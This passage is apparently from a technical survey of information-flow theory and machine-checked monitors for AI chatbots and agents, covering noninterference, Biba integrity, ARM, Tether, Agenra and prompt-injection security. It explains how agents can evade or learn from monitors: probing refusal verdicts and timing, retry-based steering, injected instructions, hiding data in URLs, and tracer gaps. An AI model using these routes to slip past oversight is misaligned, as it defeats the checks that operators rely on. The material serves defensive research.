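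A single word is enough because of what Denning calls *implicit flow*. Suppose *b* starts at a nonzero value and a program runs the statement "if *a* = 0 then set *b* to 0". The program never copies *a* into *b*, but anyone who later looks at *b* can tell whether *a* was 0, even if the program skipped the assignment. Similarly, if a gate withholds an answer when the dose disagrees with the record, both withholding and releasing the answer reveal information about the record.

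Denning also noticed that a program could leak data by breaking the rules on purpose. If it had access to a confidential number, it could commit that many violations, and its owner could then count them in the list of aborted operations. Two remedies were to block violations without recording them and to record them only above some limit, but both made debugging harder. Denning preferred to check a program's information flows before it ran, which prevents the violations. That is little help with a language model, because any word it reads may affect any word it writes, so a cautious analysis would give every output the labels of everything in the input. The hospital therefore needs to log refusals and restrict which people and programs can read the log.

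### Noninterference

Labels describe the flows that a system permits. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, started from the flows that must not happen. They model a system as a machine that accepts commands from users and shows each user some output, where a "user" can also be a program. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if deleting all of the first group's commands never changes what the second group sees. In symbols, group *G* does not interfere with group *H* if

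out(*w*, *u*) = out(*w* without *G*'s commands, *u*)

for every sequence of commands *w* and every user *u* in *H*.

Goguen and Meseguer call a group "invisible" if it interferes with nobody outside it, because its members can see without being seen. A passive logger should be invisible in this sense, so switching it off should not change anything the hospital's patient or the generator receives.

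The monitor behind a binding gate can't be invisible, because the patient sees a notice instead of an answer whenever the monitor issues "withhold". Another of their definitions, *channel control*, fits better. Under channel control, two groups can affect each other only through a named set of commands. The hospital can name two commands, "release" and "withhold", and require that nothing else the monitor does affects the patient's screen. A separate rule can cover the monitor's effect on the generator. Goguen and Meseguer allow rules to depend on the history so far, so the hospital could forbid any such effect unless a nurse has authorised a revision.

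The definition of noninterference covers only the outputs in the formal model. If a busy monitor slows the computer and the generator can detect this, a proof of noninterference does not cover the slowdown unless the formal model includes it. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude inference, in which someone works out a forbidden fact from several permitted ones.

### Why one run cannot establish it

Suppose an inspector watches one conversation. The chatbot drafts four sentences about paracetamol, the monitor returns "release", and the same four sentences appear on the patient's phone. The inspector can confirm from this run that the gate changed nothing, but not that the chatbot would have written the same draft without the monitor. The two programs might share a memory file, or an earlier refusal might have led the generator to leave something out. The conversation could look the same whether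 or not the monitor had influenced the draft.

To settle the question, the inspector needs to know what happens in another run, without the monitor. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a rule about whole sets of traces, unlike an ordinary rule, which can be checked on each trace by itself. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because a trace is acceptable only if the system can also produce a matching trace, with the first group's commands removed and the second group's view unchanged. An example outside security is the requirement that the average response time over all runs be under a second, since a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

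As Schneider noted, a mechanism that watches a single run can't enforce a ban on information flow exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule that implies the ban. For example, the hospital could forbid all messages from the monitor to the generator. A gate can check that rule during the run, and if messages are the only route between the programs, no information flows from the monitor to the generator. Some agent monitors with machine-checked proofs similarly rely on label tracking.

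Replaying a conversation can reveal a flow of information from the monitor to the generator. An engineer holds the generator's random choices fixed and runs the same conversation twice, once with the real monitor and once with a substitute that always returns "release". If the drafts differ and nothing else changed, the monitor influenced the generator. If the drafts match, the engineer has learned only about that conversation, whereas noninterference must hold for all conversations.

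When the random choices can't be fixed, the engineer has to compare how often each draft appears. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it obeys a rule that restricts only which outputs are possible. But one way to build this system is to always output the secret bit, which leaks it completely. Even if the system chooses among the three options with equal probability, its output matches the secret two times in three. A list of the drafts that a language model *can* produce would miss this kind of leak.

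### From the draft to the monitor

The monitor has to read the draft, and the draft may mislead it. Kenneth Biba studied the general problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He focused on who could corrupt information, whereas earlier rules for military computers controlled who could read it. For example, many people need to read a database of interstate transport routes, but almost nobody should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.

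The Biba model assigns an integrity level to each program and piece of data. Under its *strict integrity* policy, a program may not read data below its level, or change data or call programs above it. These rules prevent data from reaching a higher integrity level, even through a chain of intermediate programs.

Applied literally, the policy would make an output monitor impossible. The hospital relies on the monitor, so its level is high. Nobody vouches for the draft, so the draft's level is low, and the monitor may not read it. Biba describes two alternatives:

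- **Low-water mark.** A program may read anything, but its level then drops, as in the integrity rule for agents described earlier. The monitor's level would fall with the first draft, after which its verdicts could no longer control a high-integrity gate. MITRE's report concedes that programs can cut themselves off from things they need in this way, and that only a restart restores them.
- **Ring policy.** A program keeps its level and may read anything, but it has to validate what it reads, and someone has to verify that it does.

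Output monitors work under the ring policy, whether or not their designers use the term. A short program that compares the dose in a draft with the record can meet the requirement because it ignores everything else in the draft, including any argument for release. A language model has no such boundary between relevant and irrelevant text. *Causality Laundering* gives a related reason for keeping language models out of ARM's decisions, which is that an attack on a model can also defeat a check made by that model.

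The low-water mark suggests a partial remedy for monitors that are language models. If the hospital restarts the monitor for every draft, a misleading sentence can affect only the verdict on the draft that contains it. Rules about several answers still need a memory, but a small automaton can store only facts such as "record opened", with none of the generator's text.

Biba's third rule forbids a low-integrity program from calling a high-integrity one, which is what happens when the generator calls the monitor. The generator may then choose when to call and what to show, so the gate should make the call and supply the draft itself. The reviewer in Codex CLI is an example of the problem, since it receives the agent's own argument for an action along with the action.

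### From the monitor to the text

The monitor should affect what the patient reads only by deciding whether to release or withhold each answer. Comparing released answers with their drafts shows whether the monitor changed them, but the notices that replace withheld answers need a check too. If the hospital had eight different notices and the monitor selected which one to send, a hostile monitor could use each selection to pass three bits of its own to the patient.

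Goguen and Meseguer's example of a hidden file shows how uniform a system's responses must be. Suppose some users can create, change or delete a file, and their commands must not interfere with another user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always tell that user that it doesn't exist, whatever the others have done since. The reply "You may not read this file" would reveal that the file exists.

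The monitor might also affect the text indirectly. The reviewer that Chen and colleagues audited could change variables in an open shell session. If the generator uses the same session, such a change could affect its next draft, which the gate would then release unchanged.

### From the verdict back to the generator

Designers most easily overlook the flow of verdicts back to the generator, because a refusal seems to end the exchange. Biba's 1977 MITRE report was stricter about this than most designers of agents are today. It generally requires that a program that calls another not learn whether the call succeeded. But an agent that got no response to a refused action would be hard to use, because it could neither try another approach nor tell the user what had gone wrong.

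The monitor's verdicts can leak only information that the monitor has access to and the generator doesn't. If the monitor applies a public list of banned phrases, the generator could in principle work out every verdict itself, so the verdicts reveal nothing new. Researchers who study databases use this idea to decide which statistical questions a database should refuse. The database decides from the earlier questions and answers, without consulting the true answer to the new question. The person asking could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing new about the data. The hospital's monitor can't work like this, because it has to compare the draft with the record.

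The number of histories that the generator could observe limits how much the verdicts can reveal. If there are *N* possible histories, the verdicts carry at most log₂ *N* bits. The table applies this limit to a session of up to 20 drafts.

| What the generator observes | Possible histories | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Release or withhold | 2²⁰, about a million | 20 bits |
| Release, withhold or "monitor timed out" | 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion | 20 × log₂ 3, about 32 bits |
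| Release or one of eight reasons for refusal | 9²⁰, about 12 billion billion | 20 × log₂ 9, about 63 bits |
| Release or withhold, and the session ends at the first refusal | 21 | log₂ 21, about 4.4 bits |
| Release or one of eight reasons, and the session ends at the first refusal | 161 | log₂ 161, about 7.3 bits |

Explaining refusals more than triples the ceiling, while ending the session at the first refusal cuts it by more than three quarters. The fourth row has 21 histories because the refusal can come at any of 20 drafts or not at all.

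How much a generator can learn about the record from the monitor's verdicts depends on the policy. Suppose the record sets one of 16 possible limits on a dose, and the monitor withholds any answer that states a dose above the limit. A generator without access to the record could propose a dose in the middle of the range, halve the remaining range after each verdict, and identify the limit in four drafts. If the monitor instead required the exact dose in the record, the generator might need 15 drafts. Ending the session at the first refusal doesn't fully protect the limit under the first policy, because the generator could start with the lowest dose and work upwards until a refusal identified the limit.

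Ordinary use reveals much less than these ceilings allow. If a gate releases 95% of drafts, a verdict carries at most about 0.3 bits on average, and 20 verdicts carry under six. The ceilings matter when something has steered the generator towards drafts whose verdicts are hard to predict. *Causality Laundering* makes the same point about agents, that one refusal may reveal little but a systematic series of attempts can map what a system protects.

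The table counts only the content of the verdicts, but their timing can reveal more. If a monitor takes longer over drafts that mention a patient's other medicines, the delay is a clue to what the record contains. A generator that could distinguish 16 different delays might gain up to four extra bits per verdict, which raises the ceiling for 20 yes-or-no verdicts from 20 bits to 100. Denning deliberately left out such channels, which include a program's effect on the load of the system. The hospital can close the timing channel by returning every verdict after the same fixed delay, but then every draft waits as long as the slowest check.

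The ceilings also apply to only one session at a time. Ten sessions could reveal ten times as much if the generator keeps a memory between them, or if the same user sees all the results. If developers train the generator on past verdicts, it can retain information from them after the sessions end.

### Retries turn a gate into a selector

Suppose the chatbot has three possible answers to the question about paracetamol. Answer A, with probability 0.5, gives the dose and the interval. Answer B, with probability 0.3, gives the dose and suggests checking the packet. Answer C, with probability 0.2, only tells the patient to ring the ward. The monitor is too strict and passes only C.

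Without retries, 20% of patients read C and the other 80% see the standard notice. The hospital then adds a feature that makes the generator produce a new draft after every refusal. If the drafts are independent, the results depend on how many the hospital allows.

| Drafts allowed | Patients who read C | Patients who see the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 49% | 51% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% |
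| No limit | 100% | 0% |

With no limit on retries, the generator needs five drafts on average, and every patient reads C. The monitor has determined what every patient reads without editing a word, and each released draft matches the text on the patient's phone. Retries also hide the problem. A hospital that sends the notice to 80% of its patients will soon realise something is wrong, but one whose chatbot always replies "ring the ward" may conclude that the generator is too cautious.

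The general formulas are short. Let P(*y*) be the probability that the generator writes answer *y*, and let *p* be the total probability of all the answers that pass. With unlimited retries, a passing answer appears with probability

P(*y* | pass) = P(*y*) / *p*

and an answer that fails never appears. Every passing answer becomes 1/*p* times as likely as before, so C becomes five times as likely.

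Two standard measures describe how far this moves the released text from the generator's own distribution. The *total variation distance* is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers. It equals 1 − *p*, the total probability that the failing answers lose and the passing ones gain. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average, over the released answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability rose. That factor is always 1/*p*, so the divergence is −log₂ *p*. In the example, the distance is 0.8 and the divergence is about 2.3 bits.

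If the monitor passed B as well as C, *p* would be 0.5. Patients would read B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, with a distance of 0.5 and a divergence of one bit. The odds between B and C would stay at three to two, because a fixed pass-or-fail rule cannot favour one passing answer over another. Such a rule also cannot produce an answer the generator would never write. A monitor that passes 98% of drafts changes the distribution by a distance of only 0.02.

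A hostile monitor is more worrying. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 says "every two hours" instead of "every six hours". Without retries, the monitor can show that mistake to at most one patient in 1,000. With unlimited retries, it can reject every other draft and show the mistake to every patient, after an average of 1,000 drafts each. A limit of three drafts would reduce this to about three patients in 1,000. The hospital can still promise that the generator wrote every word the patient reads, but it can promise that the answer is typical of the generator only if it limits retries or trusts the monitor.

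The formulas assume that each draft comes from the same distribution. If the gate also returns a reason, as in the revision loops described earlier, the generator can change its next draft to suit the monitor, and the monitor may then do more than select among drafts.

### A monitor that records its refusals

*Causality Laundering* (April 2026) presents the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which treats a refusal as an event that may influence an agent's later actions. It addresses leaks that begin when the monitor refuses a forbidden action attempted by an agent under an attacker's influence. The agent then uses what it can infer from the refusal, such as the existence of a protected record, in an action that looks harmless. Ordinary label tracking does not flag the second action, because no protected data reached the agent.

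ARM sits between the agent and its tools and builds a graph of the session. The graph contains tool calls, the data they return, individual fields of that data, and refused calls. Its links connect each call to the data it used and the data it produced. Each piece of data has one of five trust levels. From lowest to highest, these are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, the user's messages, and the operator's instructions. Data from several sources takes the lowest of their levels. This rule is the integrity counterpart of Denning's join and works much like Biba's low-water mark. By default, ARM refuses a call if the call depends on anything ranked below trusted tool output.

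When ARM refuses a call, it adds the refused call to the graph and links it to the next call the agent makes. It then refuses any call that such a link reaches. ARM can't detect whether the refusal influenced the model, so the link records only a possible influence.

The paper tests two versions of ARM that differ only in how they trace data. The simpler version checks whether each value in a call has appeared earlier in the session. The full version uses the graph. There are three scenarios:

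- The agent sends a message based on what it inferred from a refusal. The simpler version finds no protected data in the message and allows it.
- Text from an untrusted email passes through a formatting tool into a new message. The simpler version finds the text in the formatting tool's output and looks no further back.
- The agent sends a message to an untrusted address from a contact record whose name field is trusted. The simpler version treats the record as a single item.

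The full version blocked the final action in all three scenarios, and the simpler version blocked it in none. The full version's checks took less than a millisecond, while a typical call to a language model takes a tenth of a second or more. The enforcement code is short enough for a person to read. The paper reports about 910 lines of Python, although the module sizes it lists add up to somewhat more.

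The three-out-of-three result is weaker evidence than it appears, because each scenario was built by hand so that one feature of the graph would decide the outcome. The test shows that the features work as intended, but not how often real attacks would depend on them. The simpler version was deliberately minimal and did not represent rival systems such as FIDES or CaMeL. The paper also reports no false-alarm rate and no large-scale trial with a frontier model choosing the actions.

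False alarms could be common. Suppose a hospital agent mistypes a patient's number, and ARM refuses to open the wrong record. If the agent's next call books an appointment for the right patient, ARM blocks the booking because it is linked to the refusal. The published algorithm appears to treat the blocked booking as another refusal and link it to the third call, and so on for the rest of the session. But the paper warns that ARM can miss a leak if the agent waits or passes the information through several steps, which implies that some calls after a refusal go ahead. The prototype may therefore apply the rule more selectively than the algorithm suggests.

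Under the reading that one refusal blocks everything afterwards, the agent learns about as little as it would if the session ended at the first refusal, but a typing error can stop its work. If instead only the next call is at risk, the agent remains useful, but later refusals can reveal more. *Causality Laundering* does not claim full noninterference for ARM, on the grounds that nobody can track every implicit flow through a model whose internal reasoning is opaque.

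## Machine-checked proofs of monitors for AI agents

ARM's enforcement code is short enough for a person to read, but readers overlook mistakes. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the program's small core, called the kernel, checks every step. In 2026, several groups used proof assistants to prove theorems about monitors for AI agents. Most used Lean, and one used Isabelle, an older proof assistant.

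### What such a proof covers

Under one rule, the hospital's agent may not send a message after it has read a patient's record. To prove that a monitor enforces this rule, an engineer defines the three kinds of step (reading a record, sending a message, anything else) and a function *run*, which takes any list of proposed steps and returns the steps the monitor lets through. The theorem is that for every list *p*, *run*(*p*) contains no step that sends a message after a step that reads a record.

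Testing could not establish the theorem for lists of every length, because there are about 3.5 billion lists of 20 steps alone. The proof uses induction, which needs only two cases. First, the empty list obeys the rule. Second, if the steps let through so far obey the rule, they still do after one more proposal, because the monitor never lets a message through once the agent has read a record.

The theorem is about the function *run*, so it does not cover a Python version that the engineer writes for the hospital's product, and a mistake in that version could let through messages it should block. Lean is also a programming language, so the engineer can instead compile *run* itself and have the product call it. The proof then applies to the program that makes the decisions, provided Lean's compiler works correctly.

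Even when compiled, the proved function relies on another program to watch the agent and report each step as a record, a message or something else. The product must also stop any step that the function refuses. If the watching program reports a message as "something else", the message leaves the hospital even though the theorem is still true.

### How Tether handles a command

Reporting steps correctly is hardest for agents that type commands into a terminal, because a command such as "run this Python script" gives no hint of what the script will do. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor that runs the command first and decides afterwards. The team, from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, published it in November 2026. Tether handles each command in five steps:

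1. It starts the command in a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a scratch directory.
2. A tracer records the command's *system calls*, the requests that any program makes to the operating system to open a file, say, or connect to a network. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. A component called Isolate translates the system calls into *abstract actions*. There are 11 of these, including "read", "copy", "delete" and "upload".
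4. A policy written in Lean checks each abstract action against the current security labels. If it allows the action, it updates the labels.
5. If the policy allowed every action, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise, it discards them.

Tether either keeps a command's file changes unaltered or discards them, so it is a read-only monitor in the strict sense. Network requests are harder to handle this way because a command often needs the reply before it can continue. The proxy therefore checks each request as it arrives and forwards it if the policy has allowed everything so far. If the policy refuses a later action in the same command, the proxy may already have forwarded earlier requests.

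Sistla and colleagues illustrate the labels with an agent that has access to a company's server inventory, labelled Sensitive, and a status report, labelled Public. The policy allows uploads of Public files only.

| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report to GitHub | Upload | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
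| Upload the report to GitHub | Upload | Public until the copy, now Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that judged each command by itself would have to treat them alike. Tether refuses the third because the copy carried the inventory's label into the report.

The labels form a lattice like Denning's, and ⊔ stands for the join of two labels. Tether also keeps a label for the agent's *context*, meaning everything the agent itself has seen. The main updates are:

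- read *r*: context becomes context ⊔ label(*r*)
- write *r*: label(*r*) becomes label(*r*) ⊔ context
- copy *s* to *d*: label(*d*) becomes label(*s*) ⊔ label(folder of *d*)

Copying the inventory does not show it to the agent, so the context keeps its label and the agent can still upload public files. If the agent prints the inventory on its screen, the context becomes Sensitive, and the full policy blocks every upload to an outside site.

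Labels also follow data through any number of copies. Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, Amazon's rule language for agents, which keeps a log of past events but no labels on files. A Dogwood rule has to spell out the route the data took. If an agent has *m* ways to copy a file, there are *m*^*j* possible chains of *j* copies. With five ways to copy, a rule needs 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 patterns to cover chains of up to three copies, and a chain of four matches none of them. A broader Dogwood rule could refuse to upload any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless files.

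### What Lean checks in Tether

Lean checks four general theorems about Tether's policy language, which hold for any lattice of labels:

- **A denial overrides permissions.** If one rule in a policy denies an action, adding more permissive rules cannot allow it.
- **Nothing bypasses a required policy.** A policy can name another policy as a requirement. If the required policy denies an action, so does the whole.
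- **Order does not matter.** Rearranging the rules never changes a verdict.
- **A denied action leaves the security state unchanged.** The attempt alters no label and gains the agent no privileges.

The property proved in the last theorem limits what Tether can detect. Tether's verdict depends only on the security state and the proposed action, so after a refusal it evaluates the next action as if the agent had never made the attempt. A refused attempt therefore can't help an agent get a later action approved, but Tether can't catch the leaks that ARM targets, in which an agent acts on what it inferred from a refusal.

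A policy that allowed everything would satisfy all four theorems. Sistla and colleagues therefore also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they tested, for every starting state and for sequences of actions of any length. For example, data labelled Secret never leaves the local network, and an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can no longer gain administrator privileges. A language model wrote these proofs, which is harmless because Lean checks them. A person still has to read each theorem's statement and judge whether it is the property the company wanted.

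All these theorems are about abstract actions. They apply to a real computer only if several unproved parts work: the operating system's kernel, the tracer, the file-system layer, the proxy, Isolate's translation, and Lean's own kernel, compiler and runtime. Tether's proofs make the decision-making part verifiable in Anderson's sense, but not the whole trusted computing base, since Linux alone has tens of millions of lines of source code.

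Isolate cannot always determine where data went, so it treats any possible flow as a real one. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Isolate reports a copy, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This avoids missed flows but causes some false alarms.

### Tether on recorded runs

To measure both kinds of error, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two collections. MonitoringBenchHonest has system-administration tasks in 88 Linux containers, and LinuxArena has more than 340 software-engineering tasks in 10 environments. The agent did only its assigned task in benign runs and also pursued a harmful side task in adversarial runs. The researchers also replayed the same runs through Auto Mode, the model-based reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy pasted into its instructions.

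| | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked (of 199) | MonitoringBenchHonest: false alarms (of 218) | LinuxArena: attacks blocked (of 145) | LinuxArena: false alarms (of 1,372) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 (100%) | 5 (2.3%) | 145 (100%) | 69 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 (86.9%) | 77 (35.3%) | 142 (97.9%) | 78 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 (82.4%) | 32 (14.7%) | 143 (98.6%) | 23 (1.7%) |

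The perfect score covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that started background processes or used databases, runs they could not replay from start to finish, and runs that depended on outside services they could not imitate. They also left out *semantic* attacks, such as malicious code written into a file that the agent was allowed to edit. These attacks don't change any label in a suspicious way, so rules about labels cannot detect them.

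The paper gives percentages for these exclusions but not the number of runs removed, so readers cannot work out what share of all the attacks Tether would have stopped. Runs that could be settled only by judging their content made up 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena. Of the rest, a stricter policy that bans background processes and databases could intercept 36.3% and 71.5%. Such a ban stops honest work along with attacks, so these figures are weak evidence of how well Tether tells the two apart.

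The selection also tilts the comparison with Auto Mode in Tether's favor, because it removed the attacks that a language model might catch and Tether cannot. Sistla and colleagues used no information about the side tasks when they adapted their policy to each environment, but they did refine it by running drafts on benchmark traces, so a fresh set of runs might well produce more errors. Still, the comparison shows that giving a language model an exact policy did not make it apply the policy exactly. Auto Mode let through requests to sites outside the permitted list and missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

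Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected system files, often made while installing software. Another seven came from contact with undeclared sites. Sistla and colleagues regard these 57 refusals as correct applications of the policy. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the disk, which opens secret files whether or not the agent needs them.

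Most refusals can be mistaken even when the false-alarm rate is low. Tether's overall false-alarm rate was 4.7%. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would stop that run and about 47 honest ones.

### Agenra: permissions that run out

Tether's policy can allow the same upload any number of times. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) instead studies permissions that an agent uses up, such as the right to send one message. Before each tool runs, a Python program calls the monitor's compiled Lean core, which checks the call and deducts it from the agent's quota. Python runs the tool only after this step, and the agent does not get the quota back if the tool fails.

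Widening a single-use permission can make a monitor block a message it previously allowed. Suppose a hospital's agent may send one message to the ward and one to the pharmacy, and the monitor checks the two permissions in that order. The agent can write to the pharmacy and then the ward. If the hospital widens the first permission to "the ward or the pharmacy", the message to the pharmacy uses up that permission, and the monitor blocks the message to the ward because the remaining permission covers only the pharmacy. The agent can also now write to the pharmacy twice, which the hospital did not intend.

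A better search would not solve this in general. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent first requests A. The monitor has to count that request against one of the permissions. Counting it against the first rules out a later B, counting it against the second rules out a later C, and the monitor can't predict which the agent will request.

Agenra's main theorem gives conditions under which a policy change preserves existing work. If every charge that succeeds under the old permissions has a matching successful charge under the new ones, and the two sets of counters stay suitably related, the new policy admits every sequence of calls that the old one admitted, whatever its length. Raising a quota or adding a permission at the end of the list always meets these conditions. Shivakumar and colleagues tried the check on 51 changes they had written themselves.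 It certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke something.

Preserving work is different from being safe, since raising the quota on messages also lets the agent send a second one.

Other theorems cover the calls themselves. In one worked task, an agent is allowed to send the public fields of a confidential report to Alice once, with a reviewer's approval. Agenra's combined result is that every message it lets through has a body produced by the designated redaction tool, goes to the address found by the designated directory lookup, and uses up an approval for that exact message. At most one message is sent, even if the mail tool fails. This result assumes that the redaction tool removes what it should, the directory is right, the system tracks every input to every value, calls happen one at a time, and Python runs exactly the call that Lean checked.

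A real system could violate several of these assumptions. Agenra separates the agent from the monitor's data only with ordinary Python objects, so an agent that could run its own code in the same process might bypass the monitor. The policy can also allow messages it should block. In the worked task, the rule lets an agent pass an attacker's text through the redaction tool and send the result to Alice, because it checks which tool produced the message and not what went into the tool. Shivakumar and colleagues point this out but don't change their example.

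The checks are fast. Complete tasks of three to five calls took a median of 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds with the Lean core, up to twice as long as with a Python version of the same monitor. In a trial with a fixed attack, the language model Qwen sent the confidential report in 15 of 20 runs without a guard and in none with Agenra, which then used an earlier policy. A guard that Shivakumar and colleagues had written by hand, without proofs, also stopped the attack in all 20 runs. Such a small trial can't show what a proof adds, because the proof covers sequences of calls that the trial didn't test.

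### Alignment Contracts: any proposal, if the monitor observes it

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a theorem that makes no assumption about the agent. Their intended application is agents that a company uses to attack its own website and report the weak points. Such an agent must be able to attack its client's systems, but no one else's. In their example, the contract lets the agent test only addresses under example.com, using only the web methods GET and HEAD (which fetch information) and at most 10,000 requests, and report only to the client's dashboard.

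The monitor lets a proposed action through if it passes five checks. The target must be in scope, the contract must allow this kind of action, the contract must not forbid it, the total cost so far must stay within budget, and any declared disclosure must go to an approved recipient. If *P* is any finite sequence of proposed actions, and Run(*P*) is the part of it that the monitor lets through under contract *C*, the theorem is that

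Run(*P*) satisfies *C*, for every *P*.

The proof is the same induction as for the hospital's *run* function. It holds for any sequence *P*, whether a careful model, a confused one or an attacker wrote it. Suppose a page on the client's site contains hidden text telling the agent to send its findings to evil.com. The agent may obey, but the request fails the first check.

The theorem is easy to prove because the monitor applies the contract's own definition to each action. The hard part is meeting an assumption that David and colleagues call *effect observability*. It requires that the monitor receive a correct description of every real effect of the agent before it happens, and that the effect cannot happen if the monitor refuses it. The researchers list the resulting obligations and state that Lean does not prove them. They provide a model and proofs, but no working monitor.

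An engineer could break the assumption by putting the monitor in the wrong place. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect that the agent has opened an encrypted connection to a website, but not whether the request inside is a GET or a forbidden POST. To enforce this contract, the monitor has to run where the request is still unencrypted. Checking domain names is also unreliable, because an approved name can later point to a different machine.

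Even with perfect observation, the monitor receives only a summary of each action. For a web request, the summary includes the destination, the method and the size, but not the content or the rest of the address. An agent that hid a password in the address of a page on an approved site would pass all five checks. Tether can handle such leaks better, at least for files, because it tracks where the data came from.

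### Relative security: what an injection adds

Contracts require someone to write down what an agent may disclose. Noninterference requires no such list, but it forbids even disclosures the agent is meant to make, such as sharing its user's free hours, which are private data, when a stranger emails to request a meeting. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids both problems by comparing the agent with a better-behaved copy of itself.

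The copy, or *reference agent*, follows the same fixed plan under the same monitor, but its language model never obeys instructions hidden in emails or web pages. A *leak* is a pair of runs with the same attacker input but different user secrets, in which the attacker observes something different. The real agent is *relatively secure* if the reference agent can leak every pair of secrets that the real agent can, even if it takes a different input. For example, an assistant passes if an email tricks it into revealing only the user's free hours, because an honest meeting request would make the reference agent reveal them too. It fails if the email also draws out a password-reset code, because the reference agent cannot be made to leak that code.

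Dongol's main theorem concerns a *fence*, a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. If the fence withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and never gives them back, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan and whichever texts its model obeys. Isabelle checked the proof, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents. Some of them show how much depends on detail:

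| Control | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the message tool before the agent reads the untrusted email | Secure |
| Withdraw it after the email, but before the agent reads a new secret | Leaks what the agent already had in memory |
| Ask the user to approve the next message, whatever it says | Leaks, because the injection can use the approval first |
| Ask the user to approve the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can time the agent's steps |
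| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the model always respects the marks |

These agents are a few lines long, and Dongol offers them as tests of the definition, not as evaluations of real products.

The fence theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys. The second assumption is a serious limitation because a real language model receives refusals of its calls as input and may change its behavior in response. The definition also requires a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted. Most coding agents, including those that Tether monitors, choose each step as they go, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

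Dongol lists seven further conditions for a deployment. For example, refusals must be invisible to the attacker, and a new session must clear everything the model retains from untrusted text. An agent with long-term memory would break the condition on new sessions. A hospital that treated its appointments calendar as a trusted source while letting outsiders add entries would break another condition, on trusted channels.

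The definition counts some leaks as secure. Suppose the reference agent lets a stranger guess a secret code and replies "right" or "wrong". For any two codes, some guess would get different replies, so the reference agent can leak the difference between them. The real agent would therefore count as secure even if an injection made it send the whole code. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules this out by fixing the reference agent's input before anyone knows the secret. The fence theorem also holds for that definition.

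A follow-up paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), extends the same comparison from leaks to an agent's actions. An agent that must pay an invoice fails the test if hidden text makes it send a second payment or delete an email, since no invoice would make the reference agent do either. It passes if the text makes it pay Mallory instead, because an ordinary invoice from Mallory would have had the same result. Whoever wrote the plan would have to deal with that attack, for example by checking payees against a list.

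### Finding the gap between the model and the running system

Nobody can prove that a tracer reports everything, so Sistla and colleagues tested theirs. They generated small workflows in which they knew where the data went, such as a sensitive file passing through two others before an upload. Linux offers many ways to move data between files, so a program carried out each step by a randomly chosen method. If the policy gave a different result for Isolate's record of the run than for the true data flow, they had found a bug.

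They also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to break Tether on ten tasks, with up to 15 attempts at each. Against an early version, 40% of the attacks succeeded, partly because Isolate missed hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. The theorems did not reveal these failures because they assume the list of abstract actions is correct.

Agenra's evaluation found a different kind of mismatch. Shivakumar and colleagues modelled a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised its free quota from five messages to ten. Lean certified the change. When they ran Dyad's own quota code, they found that it refunds failed messages and resets the quota after a time. Their model does neither, so the certificate is sound only for successful messages within one period. In another test, they registered a tool with fewer effects than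 it really had, and the monitor let it carry out an undeclared deletion.

A hospital that bought a proved monitor could look for the same faults. Its engineers could have the agent try to send a harmless marked record by every route they can think of, and check that the monitor's log correctly describes each attempt. Each hole they find has a definite cause that they can repair, which is rarely true of a mistake by a model-based monitor. They would learn much less from finding no holes. Anderson's doubt about tiger teams also applies to Tether's final score of zero, because that score came from one attacking model, ten tasks and only the kinds of action that Tether already covers.

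## Conformance tests of gates on streamed text

A *conformance test* checks whether a program follows its specification, not whether the specification is good. Such tests can cover details that a proof about a model of the program leaves out, such as whether the running program checks a piece of text before or after sending it. That order matters most when a chatbot streams its answers.

A streaming chatbot sends its text in *chunks* of a few characters or words. Suppose a hospital forbids its chatbot to tell anyone to take paracetamol every two hours, and a bad draft arrives as "Take paracetamol", " every two" and " hours". The hospital can't recall a chunk once it has reached the patient's phone, so a gate that sends each chunk before scanning the text will detect the forbidden advice too late to stop it from reaching the patient. If engineers tested this gate only on complete answers,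 it would still pass, because it identifies every violation.

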